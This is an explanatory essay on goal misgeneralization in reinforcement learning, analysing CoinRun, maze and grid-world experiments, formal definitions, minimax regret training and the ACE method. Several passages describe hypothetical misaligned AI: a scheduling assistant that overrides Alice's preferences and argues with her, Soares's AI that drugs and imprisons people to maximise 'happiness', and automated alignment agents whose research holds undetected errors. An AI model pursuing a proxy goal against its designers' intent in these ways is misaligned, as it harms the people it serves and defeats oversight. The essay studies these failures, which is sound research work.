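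In the toy case, anyone can at least look up the reward function. Shah and colleagues could not do this for InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. The model nevertheless gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspected that training had included few harmful questions, so the goal "give an informative answer" was consistent with the feedback. However, OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness first. If they would have preferred the shoplifting advice to a refusal, the model had learned what they rewarded, and the case is not goal misgeneralization. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions were noisy, with some raters preferring the harmful answer and others not. Shah and colleagues left the case undecided. Deciding it would require knowing how raters would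 have scored answers they may never have seen.

### Ambiguity as a theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* formalizes the relabelling problem. The paper is mainly about how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, but one of its lemmas applies to goals in general.

Let S be the set of distributions available in training. In CoinRun, for example, S would contain the distribution of levels with the coin at the far right. Let U be the training objective and Ũ some other objective. The environment has goal-environment ambiguity between U and Ũ if, for every distribution σ in S,

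the policies that are optimal for U under σ = the policies that are optimal for Ũ under σ.

This requirement is weaker than requiring equal rewards. If reaching the wall earned a reward of 3 and reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, the rewards in the simplified game would differ, but the best policies in training would be the same.

Ũ diverges substantially from U if, under some distribution, every policy that is optimal for Ũ is "very suboptimal" for U. The paper sets no threshold for "very". An agent is a rule that supplies a policy for each distribution. It is robustly capable for an objective on a set of distributions if each policy it supplies there is optimal for that objective. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent is robustly capable for U in training, but on new distributions is robustly capable for some other objective and very suboptimal for U.

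The lemma concerns a training strategy that may output any agent that is robustly capable for U on S. If the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, this strategy may output an agent that misgeneralizes. The proof constructs one:

1. Take an agent that is optimal for Ũ under every possible distribution, inside and outside training. In the simplified CoinRun this is a perfect wall-runner.
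2. Because of the ambiguity, its policies are also optimal for U on every training distribution.
3. It is therefore robustly capable for U in training, so the training strategy may output it.
4. Because Ũ diverges from U, there is a distribution where the agent does very badly by U while remaining optimal for Ũ. This distribution cannot be in S, where its policies are optimal for both.

Step 2 needs only half of the ambiguity condition: whatever is optimal for Ũ is also optimal for U. The proof therefore also works for training levels that are non-distinguishing as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* defines the term, because that definition requires only this half.

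The argument would hold equally well for designers with the opposite wishes. If reaching the wall is the training objective and reaching the coin is the rival, the same four steps show that training may output a coin-collector, which now counts as the failure. The formal work shows that the training distributions cannot separate the two objectives. The lemma takes U as given, so it assumes which objective is the goal and which is the deviation.

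The conclusion also depends heavily on the assumption about the training strategy. The paper describes a strategy as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. A strategy that keeps training until the agent passes some threshold is not indifferent between an agent that passes and one that doesn't. If we grant that training may produce any capable agent, the proof only has to show that a capable agent with the wrong goal exists, which is not difficult when the levels are ambiguous.

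Real training is far from indifferent between capable agents. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents ran to the end of the level whichever random seed they started from, and the agent they trained to reach a line strongly preferred yellow. This is consistent with the lemma, whose notion of indifference concerns what developers know. Developers who understood their network's inductive biases could overcome this indifference by ruling out some of the capable agents in advance, even with ambiguous levels. In CoinRun, though, they would only have learned to expect the wrong goal, and would still have had to change the levels, the network or the training method to get an agent that collects the coin.

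### The dispute over the word

If training doesn't settle which behaviour is right in new situations, "misgeneralization" may be a poor name for choosing the wrong one. Nate Soares objected to the term in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (2023), though for a different reason. He described two AI systems that both seem, in training, to be trying to make people happy, for example by telling jokes and buying flowers. One cares about something close to happiness, and when it becomes powerful it locks people in cells and fills them with opiates. The other never pursued happiness, and its kind behaviour came from a balance of other desires, such as for energy and memory, that breaks down once it has more options.

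Soares considered the word "misgeneralization" misleading for both systems, and more so for the one with mixed desires. He compared that system to primates that became smarter and invented condoms. The primates did not wrongly extend a concept of genetic fitness to a new environment, because they had never had the concept. He also feared that treating the two problems as one would make both easy to dismiss, because people could object that a smarter AI will surely understand what they mean by "happiness". He argued that understanding the concept does not make an AI pursue it.

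Steven Byrnes replied that Soares was treating generalization as a mental act of the agent. Byrnes used the word for whatever an agent trained with rewards in some situations then does in others. In his account, the "mis" expresses the programmer's point of view. A commenter called Joe accepted this but still found "misgeneralization" unhelpful, because it suggests "some natural correct generalization". He proposed "malgeneralization" for an outcome that is merely unwelcome. Byrnes answered that programmers routinely say their software did "the wrong thing", meaning wrong relative to a specification, a plan or an idea in their heads. Joe conceded that this use was not entirely wrong, but still thought it did more harm than good. He also had doubts about "malgeneralization", since people might take it as short for "malicious generalization".

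Byrnes is right about how the term "misgeneralization" is used, but Joe is right that it can mislead. It does little harm in CoinRun, where hardly anyone doubts that the agent is meant to get the coin. In the line-and-gem maze, it can give the impression that the training levels specified the intended goal and the agent failed to learn it.

Another commenter defended the term by tying it to behaviour. In training, several goals would have described the CoinRun agent equally well, including getting the coin and getting to the right. Moving the coin shows that "getting the coin" does not always describe the agent's behaviour. This describes the measurement accurately, but it doesn't explain why the result counts as misgeneralization. "Getting to the right" still described the agent after the coin was moved, so one could equally say that the agent had generalized that goal perfectly.

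In a comment, one of the CoinRun paper's authors applied what they call "our definition" to two cases. They classified the opiate case as misspecification, because an agent rewarded for making people happy still does well on its training objective, and the case of mixed desires as goal misgeneralization. They also called the definition "flawed in many ways", because an agent's goal may concern things that exist in its model of the world but not in the states over which the reward function is defined, and because it is "generally sketchy to extend the reward function beyond the training distribution". They knew of no alternative without similarly large flaws.

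The commenter's own classification depends on that sketchy step. If "happiness" in the reward covers drugged people in cells, the opiate-dispensing AI is doing fine on its training objective and the objective is misspecified, but if it doesn't, the same behaviour is goal misgeneralization. A reward based on people's smiles and thanks during training would fit both readings, because no drugged prisoner ever contributed to it. Another reader of the post similarly said that it seemed to matter whether these people really are happy.

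### Intent as an ordinary fact

Byrnes's programmer suggests a reply to the relabelling argument. What designers want is a fact about them, whether or not it appears in a formula. CoinRun's designers made the coin the only source of reward in 2018, years before anyone moved it to test an agent's goals. Deciding after watching the agent that the goal had always been the wall would be like changing an exam's answer key after reading the answers. On this view, relabelling shows only that the designers' intention can't be inferred from the training rewards, and there was never any reason to expect that it could be.

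Designers' intentions can settle cases they never thought about. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI assistant trained to schedule Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met her friends in restaurants. During the pandemic it keeps booking restaurants, although it has learned that she would prefer video calls, and even tries to talk her out of them. No one had given it a rule for pandemics, but if someone had described the situation to its designers beforehand, they would have said at once that the assistant should follow Alice's preference.

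The designers' prior intentions do not settle every case. Someone who had trained an agent on yellow lines and was asked, before the test, whether it should prefer a yellow gem or a red line might reasonably have had no view. If they later chose one, they would be making a new decision rather than reporting an existing intention. A workable check on a claimed failure is therefore whether the designers could have named the right behaviour before seeing what the agent did. They could have done so for the relocated coin, but the "if" in the caption about the gem and the line suggests that the question was still open when the results were in.

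A further complication is that experiments built to produce the failure can use an intended goal that the experimenters do not hold themselves. Langosco and colleagues put the cheese in the corner of every training maze so that an agent could learn to go to the corner, and an agent that had learned to find cheese would have spoiled the demonstration. The "intended goal" belongs to an imagined designer who wants the cheese and has trained on the wrong mazes. This is a reasonable device, since real designers could easily be in this position. If someone trained this network on these mazes and wanted cheese, they would be disappointed. That conditional claim requires no stipulation about what anybody actually wanted.

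Developers of real systems usually do have an intended goal, but they may not be able to score the system against it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives the example of an agent that learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether pieces of code are correct. If every training label is right, "predict whether the code is correct" and "predict what the engineer would say" differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. The developers plainly want the agent to judge correctness. Such a clear intention would be enough for a verdict in CoinRun, where anyone can see whether the character has touched the coin, but the engineer who would have to mark the agent's answers on the subtly faulty code cannot tell which of them are right.

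## How much training must show the difference

Unlike the engineer, CoinRun's designers can add training levels in which the coin is away from the end wall and reward the agent only for reaching the coin. Since 2022, several groups have measured how many of these levels an agent needs to learn to pursue the coin.

### A few random coins

Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, varying the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. When just 2% of the levels had randomly placed coins, the agents ran past the coin far less often in the test, and larger shares helped further. In a training set of 100,000 levels, 2% would be 2,000.

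The corner maze needed much more variation. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner, and enlarged the region from size 1 to size 16. The agents did better in fully random mazes as the region grew, but they still relied on location until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised the experimenters, because going to the corner no longer guaranteed the cheese. The larger region may have left the agents with another proxy, since they could go to the upper right first and then look for the cheese, and training would hardly ever penalize this.

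In CoinRun, however, Shah and colleagues found that moving the coin a short way in many levels was enough. They spread the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of the training levels, and the resulting agents collected coins anywhere in the level. Langosco and colleagues had also succeeded in CoinRun by moving the coin a long way in a few levels. The maze result shows that a small displacement is not always enough.

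### When a rare failure costs almost nothing

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain why a few distinguishing levels may not be enough. A level is distinguishing by a margin C if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best return under the intended goal, but another proxy-optimal policy may still do well there. When C is above zero, some levels are neither distinguishing by that margin nor non-distinguishing, such as a maze where pursuing the proxy adds only a few steps.

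The paper describes a change from training to deployment with two proportions, the share of distinguishing levels in training (α) and in deployment (β), where 0 ≤ α < β ≤ 1. The original CoinRun experiment had α = 0. The worrying case is an α close to 0 with a β close to 1.

Standard reinforcement learning aims for the highest average return over the training levels. Real training stops short of the very best policy, so the paper counts any policy within ε of the best average as an acceptable result. Let V(π; Λ) be the average return of policy π over a distribution of levels Λ, under the intended goal and on a scale from 0 to 1, and let V*(Λ) be the best possible average. The first theorem states that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and for which

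V(π; Λ_train) ≥ V*(Λ_train) − ε

V(π; Λ_deploy) < V*(Λ_deploy) − βC.

The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training mazes and elsewhere in 1%, and ε is 0.02. A perfect policy earns 0.9 in every maze. A policy that always runs to the corner earns 0.9 when the cheese is there and nothing otherwise. A slow cheese-seeking policy always finds the cheese but takes a few unnecessary steps.

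| | Perfect policy | Corner-runner | Slow cheese-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return, cheese in the corner | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.88 |
| Return, cheese elsewhere | 0.9 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Average in training | 0.9 | 0.891 | 0.88 |
| Largest shortfall in any maze | 0 | 0.9 | 0.02 |

Both imperfect policies have training averages within 0.02 of the best, and the corner-runner has the higher one. The corner-runner earns nothing if the cheese is never in the corner after deployment. If the cheese were away from the corner in 3% of the training mazes, the corner-runner's training average would fall to 0.873, below the cheese-seeker's and no longer within ε of the best.

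The theorem shows only that a near-optimal average does not rule out the corner-runner, not that training will find it. Nobody can use it to predict a threshold for a real training run, because the run's ε isn't known in advance.

### Training against the worst level

The last row of the table suggests a different objective. The shortfall of a policy in a level is its regret:

G(π; θ) = V*(θ) − V(π; θ),

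where θ is the level. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible. One can picture it as a game in which an adversary, a program that chooses the training levels, looks for levels where the policy has high regret while the policy learns to reduce it. Against a corner-runner, the adversary would choose mazes with the cheese elsewhere, however rare they are in the original training set.

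According to the second theorem, every policy within ε of the minimax optimum satisfies

V(π; Λ_deploy) ≥ V*(Λ_deploy) − ε,

whatever α and β are. The proof relies on the policy's being able to see the whole level. One policy can then act optimally in every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of zero has an average regret of at most ε over any mixture of levels, including the mixture in deployment. The converse also holds, so a policy that stays within ε of the best return under every possible mixture must be an approximate minimax regret policy.

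This guarantee covers only levels that the adversary could have chosen. It also weakens if the agent sees only part of the level. Two levels may then look the same but require different moves, so no policy can be optimal in both.

Training on the levels with the lowest return, instead of the highest regret, does not work. Return is lowest in mazes where walls cut off the cheese completely, and these have no regret because no policy could do better. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in the corner maze, in most runs about 80% of the levels the adversary stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels with cheese in the corner. The agents did not learn to solve even the ordinary mazes.

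### Three grid worlds

The paper tests both objectives in three small games on a 13-by-13 grid. Two are simplified versions of the corner maze and Keys and Chests. The third, Cheese on a Dish, replaces the corner with a dish. In non-distinguishing levels, the dish is always in the same square as the cheese. Reaching either object ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to an empty dish never gets the cheese.

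The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The test levels came from the distinguishing generator. For ordinary training, which draws levels from a fixed mixture, the approximate shares needed to avoid goal misgeneralization were:

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
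| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well in non-distinguishing levels, and in the distinguishing ones they scored highly on the proxy goal.

The thresholds depend on the set-up. In Cheese on a Dish, the network receives the maze as a stack of grids, each marking where one kind of object is. The researchers marked the dish on six grids and the cheese on one to make the dish easier to learn, since nothing else about the game favours it over the cheese. With only one grid for the dish, ordinary training was fairly robust even when a small share of it showed the difference, and additional grids made it much more prone to fail. This is direct evidence that an agent needs more corrective training when its network can pick up the proxy more easily.

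Longer training helped a little. In the same game, agents trained on 0.1% distinguishing levels gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. With smaller shares of these levels, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

Those methods keep a store of 4,096 levels and train the agent only on levels from the store. One of them, PLR⊥, samples new levels from the ordinary mixture, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps the levels with the highest estimates. Another, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of stored levels. In the main experiments, these alterations could move a wall or the mouse's starting square, but they could not separate the cheese from the corner or the dish, or change the number of keys and chests.

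In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods avoided goal misgeneralization when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The strongest combination, ACCEL with exact regret values, succeeded in all three games at every positive share, down to one level in 100,000, because the adversary could find a rare distinguishing level and fill the store with similar ones. It failed when there were none to find. In a further experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues let ACCEL move the cheese and change the numbers of keys and chests, which prevented goal misgeneralization even at a share of zero.

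Success here means a high average score. When the researchers tested agents in 122 mazes that differed only in the position of the cheese, some regret-trained agents still failed to reach it when it was on certain squares. The regret-based methods also took roughly twice as much computing time as ordinary training.

### When the estimate of regret is wrong

Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible return in each level. In the two cheese games, this follows from the shortest path to the cheese. For Keys and Chests, the researchers' program checked 21,600 orders of collecting keys and opening chests. In more complex environments, the best possible return usually can't be calculated, so they also tested estimating regret as the highest return the agent has ever achieved in the level minus its current average there.

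With this estimate, ACCEL failed in Keys and Chests and did worse than ordinary training. Suppose a level contains ten keys and three chests, and the agent has never opened more than one chest there. If it now opens one every time, its estimated regret is zero, although a better policy would open two more. Chests are rare in the distinguishing levels, so an agent seldom gets a high return by chance, and the estimate stays too low. The adversary then skips the levels the agent most needs. ACCEL's copying of levels appears to have made this worse, because it could fill its store with levels that the estimate ranked too high.

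### Someone still has to reward the right thing

Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not assume that the designers know the proxy goal or can identify distinguishing levels. They do explicitly assume that the agent can train in these levels once the method finds them, and that the reward there reliably favours the intended goal. They acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases, and suggest that future work treat the intended goal in those cases as uncertain.

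The assumption about reward is directly relevant to the relabelling problem. Once 2% of CoinRun's training levels have relocated coins, some of the reward function's values for such coins affect the agent, which none did in the original training. The designers have then specified part of what they intend, and training can enforce it. If they had instead rewarded reaching the wall in those levels, the same procedure would have trained the agent to run past the coin.

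Regret-based training would enforce either choice more strongly, since it calculates regret from whatever reward function the designers supply. It could also amplify a mistake in that function. If the reward function is wrong in one rare kind of level, an agent that does what the designers want there will have high regret, and the adversary will keep selecting that kind of level until the agent stops doing what they want. The theorem still holds, but it guarantees good performance on the mistaken reward function, not on the goal the designers intended.

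Extra training levels are therefore a good remedy when designers know what they want in unusual situations and can score it, but may not think of those situations themselves. Extra levels do not help the engineer, whose rewards for subtly faulty code would be unreliable.

### One bit from a person

Armstrong and colleagues tried to solve CoinRun with ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"), a method that lets the agent see levels with relocated coins but not their rewards. The agent first trains as usual, with the coin at the far right. It then explores 50 levels with randomly placed coins, mostly moving right, and saves images from the first 50 steps in each. ACE compares these images with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produces two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

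A person makes the choice between them. The overseer looks at two pictures, one typical of high reward under each candidate, and selects the one that shows success. The agent then trains for another 100,000 steps in random-coin levels, using the selected candidate as its reward. The paper tests the agents on 50,000 levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.5% |
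| Standard agent | 59.1% |
| ACE, using the average of both candidates | 65.4% |
| ACE, after the human choice | 71.7% |

The paper emphasizes that ACE uses no new reward information from the new environment. This is true in that the agent never received a reward on a test level. But the training rewards did not show which of the two goals the designers wanted, and the overseer supplied that single bit of information. An overseer who wanted the agent to reach the end could have picked the other picture, and the next stage of training would have rewarded running past the coin. ACE's contribution is to find the two candidate goals and make it easy for the overseer to choose between them.

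The version that averages the candidates doesn't need such an answer, and it still did better than the standard agent. Averaging is a sensible precaution when an agent can achieve both goals, as it often can in CoinRun. If the agent can reach only one of two objects, such as a yellow gem and a red line, the average gives it no reason to prefer either.

Armstrong and colleagues expect the agent to eventually make the selection itself. The unrewarded levels contain no evidence for one candidate over the other, so the agent would need some other source of information about what people want. Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough*, reported that ACE tests which objective best accounts for the new data, but in the paper a human makes the choice.

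Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, had already calculated how much human input a related method needs. Their network learns N different rules from ambiguous training data, and a person then labels random examples from the new setting. Let Δ be the difference in error rate between the best rule and the next best. To select the best rule with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

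m = 2(log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

labels. For two rules and 95% confidence, this gives 9 labels if one rule is always right and the other always wrong, and 877 if their error rates differ by only 10 percentage points. ACE manages with one answer because the overseer judges pictures chosen to represent each candidate, instead of random examples. In both methods, someone who knows the intended goal has to supply the answers.

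It is also unclear how far ACE's 71.7% is from what a good coin-seeker could achieve, because none of the four agents in the comparison trained with real rewards in random-coin levels. The paper describes an ACE agent that jumped past a coin and then went back for it, while the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall. This supports the conclusion that ACE changed what the agent pursued.

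Two of the paper's five authors, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, had a commercial interest in the result because they founded Aligned AI, the company that developed ACE. Kahn reported that a patent was pending and that the company had just raised $730,000 at a valuation of $24 million. The 2023 paper calls the algorithm proprietary and does not explain how it forms its candidates, so other researchers could not reproduce the result from the paper. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach as learning a set of concepts, and states that the correct generalization is "fundamentally underspecified" when a misleading feature always accompanies the right one.

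### What a score on the test levels can establish

A program can reliably measure how often an agent gets the coin by running it through thousands of levels from a random-coin generator. But the agent must clearly beat a suitable baseline before this rate shows that it seeks coins. Armstrong and colleagues use a baseline that moves to the right at random and doesn't try to avoid monsters. The standard agent gets the coin 3.6 percentage points more often, which they suggest may be simply because it survives longer. The invisible-coin test avoids this problem by comparing an agent with itself.

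A high score is even weaker evidence about the method that produced the agent. Anyone who knows that the test moves the coin can pass by training on a few levels with randomly placed coins. This is a good way to get a coin-collecting agent, but it doesn't show that the method would work against a proxy nobody had noticed. The rules of a challenge can forbid such training, but checking whether a contestant followed them requires the training code and data. The rules must also settle whether to allow methods like ACE, which trained on levels of the test type but generated its own rewards.

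The agent may also have learned another proxy that the test does not separate from the intended goal. If every coin in the training and test levels is yellow, an agent that seeks yellow objects can score as well as one that seeks coins. A stronger test would change features that the method's developers did not know about in advance.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) applies a similar precaution to language models. AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy, using scores from public benchmarks. The researchers then tested the methods on a held-back benchmark, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large, and the best methods still reduced the problems. These results make it much less likely that the methods had merely fitted the original benchmarks, but the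 checks still depend on someone's definition of deception or sycophancy.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI agents are likely to produce alignment research that looks convincing but contains systematic errors nobody detects, even if the agents are not trying to sabotage it. One task it considers hard to supervise is deciding what a result on a substitute measure implies about alignment. In CoinRun, this would mean inferring that an agent will pursue what its designers want elsewhere because it collected most of the coins. No number of additional random-coin levels can justify that inference.

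Low scores are also ambiguous. An agent that misses the coin scores zero whether it ran past the coin to the end of the level or a monster killed it on the way there.

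## Telling a goal failure from a capability failure

Langosco and colleagues separated the two kinds of failure in CoinRun by counting each one. They counted a goal misgeneralization when the agent missed the coin and reached the end of a test level, and a capability failure when it died or got stuck on a level like those in training. The second count therefore measures how well the agent plays in general, not what went wrong in the test. If a monster kills the agent in a test level on its way past the coin, the episode is in neither count.

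Counting works in CoinRun because each level has an obvious end. For other tasks, a researcher has to decide what "staying capable" means for an agent that isn't doing the intended task. Three papers offer definitions that would classify some agents differently.

### Three definitions, line by line

| Condition | Langosco and colleagues | Shah and colleagues | *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* |
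|---|---|---|---|
| In training | High reward | Behaviour fits the intended goal | Optimal for the training objective |
| Intended goal, in the test | Low reward | Behaviour does not fit it | Very suboptimal |
| Some other goal, in the test | Explains the behaviour better than a mechanical rule does | Behaviour fits it | Optimal for it |
| Ability to achieve the intended goal in the test | Not required | Required | Not required |

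The last row matters most. Shah and colleagues added this condition because they would call the failure a capability failure if the model could not pursue the intended goal at all. They count a model as capable of a task in some setting if a developer can tune it to do the task well there more quickly than by training it from scratch. Tuning might mean rewriting a prompt or training on a little extra data. They call this definition provisional.

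One toy example is an assistant that books flights for Alice. It scores each flight using three weights, for cost, number of stops and flying at night. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, but the assistant has learned 1, −5 and 2, which fit her past bookings equally well. It then books her an expensive night flight. A developer can fix this by changing the weights, so the assistant was capable of the intended task but had the wrong goal. If Alice had wanted as few daytime flights as possible, no setting of the three weights would have served her, so this would have been a capability failure.

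Shah and colleagues also applied their definition to Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They showed it ten example dialogues about evaluating arithmetic expressions. Each expression had two unknown variables, and the model was supposed to ask for their values before answering. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher asked what 6 was and then correctly answered 8. It could still do the arithmetic, but it behaved as if its goal was to ask at least one question first. Someone else might describe this as a fixed habit of asking and then answering, with no goal involved. Whether the behavior meets Langosco and colleagues' definition depends on which of these descriptions is used.

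The definition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* is too strict because it requires the agent to be optimal for another objective. A CoinRun agent that occasionally dies on its way to the end wall is not optimal for reaching the wall. Replacing "optimal" with "near-optimal" would be a natural fix. The definition is also too permissive, because it doesn't limit what the other objective may be. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) points out that a reward function that gives the same reward for everything makes every behaviour optimal. An agent that performed perfectly in training and gets stuck in the test would therefore count as a case of goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues avoid this problem by looking for a "non-trivial" task on which the model scores near the optimum, and Langosco and colleagues avoid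 it with a calculation.

### Agents and devices

The calculation follows a method proposed in *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). The paper starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people predict some things from their physical workings and others by treating them as rational agents with beliefs and desires. Physics works better for a falling stone, since "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why the stone follows a parabola. For a network that plays Go, a mechanical description would be a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. A thermostat is a borderline case.

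Orseau and colleagues turn this into a comparison of two probabilities for an observed path through a grid:

1. A device is a fixed rule that picks a move from the last move and the kind of square directly ahead. Work out how probable the path is under each possible rule, and average over the rules. This gives p_dev.
2. An agent has a goal. For one candidate goal, find the best moves from every square. Assume that the agent makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and average over all values of ε from 0 to 1.
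3. Repeat this for every candidate goal and average the results. This gives p_agt.
4. If "agent" and "device" were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the path came from an agent is

P(agent) = p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev).

Suppose something takes ten steps to the right across open floor, and one of four candidate goals lies straight ahead. For that goal, every step was the only best move, and the average of (1 − ε)¹⁰ over all ε is 1/11. Dividing by four for the choice of goal gives a p_agt of about 1/44, ignoring the tiny contributions of the other three goals. The average probability of the same steps over devices, many of which keep going right while the square ahead is empty, is 1/286. The agent description is therefore about six times as probable as the device description. But if the same ten steps are taken with 400 candidate goals, only one of them straight ahead, p_agt falls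 to about 1/4,400, and the device description is more than ten times as probable.

Orseau and colleagues report their results as negative log-likelihoods, −ln p, where a lower number means a better explanation. A path that went straight to a balloon scored 18.2 under the device description and 11.3 under the agent description, so it counts as an agent's. Running in circles for 25 steps scored 18.0 as a device and 37.5 as an agent, which favours the device. A third path headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. It scored 64.5 as a device, 92.1 as an agent with one fixed goal, and 30.3 as an agent that could change its goal along the way. Whether this path counts as a device's or an agent's therefore depends on which kinds of agent the observers allowed for.

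### The gridworld table

Langosco and colleagues tested their definition on a 20-by-20 grid. They did not use trained networks for this. Instead, they scripted four kinds of path to imitate a policy that had learned to reach one fixed square:

| Scripted path | −ln p_agt | −ln p_dev | Reported P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal unmoved, shortest path to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, shortest path to its old square (goal misgeneralization) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
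| Start moved, random steps (capability failure) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, shortest path to its new square (robust) | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Exponentiating the difference between the two scores gives the relative probability of the two descriptions. For the misgeneralizing path, the difference is 30 − 14.1 = 15.9, and e¹⁵·⁹ is about 8 million, so the agent description is about 8 million times as probable as the device description. The robust path is just as clearly an agent's. The misgeneralizing path differs in meeting the other half of the definition, low reward, which depends on where the designers say the goal is.

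For the incapable path, the device description is ahead by only 3, or a factor of about 20, which is a much weaker result. (The rounded scores give a probability of 0.047 instead of the reported 0.067.) The script took random steps for up to 50 moves, unless it crossed the familiar route. Guessing each of 50 moves from four options gives a score of 50 × ln 4 = 69.3, almost exactly the device's 69. The device description therefore predicted the path about as well as random guessing, and the agent description did slightly worse. "Device" in this row means that no goal on the list explained the path.

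Langosco and colleagues kept that list short by limiting the candidate goals in advance to reaching a single square, either one of the accessible squares or wherever the true goal was. The misgeneralizing script walked to a single square, so its goal was on the list. A policy that patrolled between two squares, or kept as far as possible from the walls, would have matched no candidate and could have been classified as a device however skilfully it moved. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a useful range of goals is generally hard and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. They mention a more realistic agent model, which involves training a system on each candidate reward function and checking how likely that system is to take the observed path, but this is intractable too.

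Orseau and colleagues ran the calculation only in this gridworld, and the CoinRun agent might not pass. "Keep moving right and jump when something is in the way" sounds like a device, and they classified a similar rule, turning whenever there is a wall ahead, as one. But getting past moving enemies from raw pixels may require a rule too complicated for any simple device. The result would depend on how complicated a device the observer is willing to consider, just as it depended on the number of goals in the ten-step example.

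### Following the wrong partner

The agent that followed its partner between coloured spheres is a better test of the definitions, because both failures occurred in the same trained network. Each training episode had its own correct order of spheres, which the agent was not given at the start. It could explore, at the risk of penalties, or follow an expert partner that visited the spheres in the correct order. The partner sometimes disappeared partway through, and the agent learned to remember the order and continue alone. Its developers never rewarded it for following, but they did train it to predict the partner's relative position as a side task, which probably made the partner easier to track.

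When the agent got stuck with its view flipped, its goal could have been described as "stay near the top of the map", but Shah and colleagues exclude trivial tasks of this sort. "Follow the partner" describes the agent's behaviour with the anti-expert well, and following a partner through a world full of obstacles is demanding. The agent's heavily negative score also helps rule out simple incompetence.

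It is less clear that the agent met the fourth condition, the ability to achieve the intended goal. Shah and colleagues wanted it to follow the anti-expert at first, notice the penalty, and then explore. In principle it could have done so, since it could observe its past reward, but it may not have been able to use that information. The partner in training was always right, so the agent had no chance to learn that a penalty can mean the partner is unreliable. A sceptic could say that the agent still had the goal of visiting the spheres in the correct order but couldn't recognize an unreliable partner.

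### An agent that cannot recognize the coin

The same objection applies to CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues themselves introduce the problem with an agent that "might not recognize the coin" when it is somewhere new, which, taken literally, is a failure of perception. In training the coin was always beside the end wall, so the network may never have learned to distinguish it from its surroundings. If so, one could say that the agent lacks a skill, much like the agent with the flipped view.

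An agent that cannot recognize the coin can count as a goal failure under one definition and a capability failure under another. Langosco and colleagues say that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding the reward function. Recognizing the coin is part of knowing what brings reward, so by their definition this is a goal failure. For Shah and colleagues, a goal failure requires that the agent be able to do the intended task. An agent cannot seek coins it cannot recognize, so by their definition this is a capability failure unless quick tuning supplies the missing skill.

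The two explanations are compatible, though. An agent that had learned to move right had little need to recognize coins, so training put little pressure on it to get good at that. If the only skill it lacks is one that only the intended goal requires, it may lack that skill because it learned a different goal. Losing the ability to jump would be different, because the agent would need it for almost any goal in the game.

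Some experiments are less exposed to the objection. In Monster Gridworld, the agent received the grid in separate layers, one for each kind of object, so it did not have to recognize apples in an image. It ate apples in both training and the test, so it plainly had the skill, but it used that skill less than the designers intended. The agent in Keys and Chests likewise opened some chests before going after useless keys.

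For CoinRun, three tests would help:

| Test | If the result is positive | If the result is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain briefly with coins in new places | The agent learns much faster than an untrained network: it was capable in Shah and colleagues' sense | It learns no faster: capability failure in their sense |
| Probe the network's internal activity for the coin's position | The network registers the coin but does not steer by it: evidence for a goal failure | The network probably doesn't register the coin: evidence for a perceptual failure |
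| Offer the coin at no cost, at a fork where both branches lead equally far right | The agent prefers the coin's branch: it recognizes the coin, but moving right matters more to it | The agent may be blind to the coin or indifferent to it |

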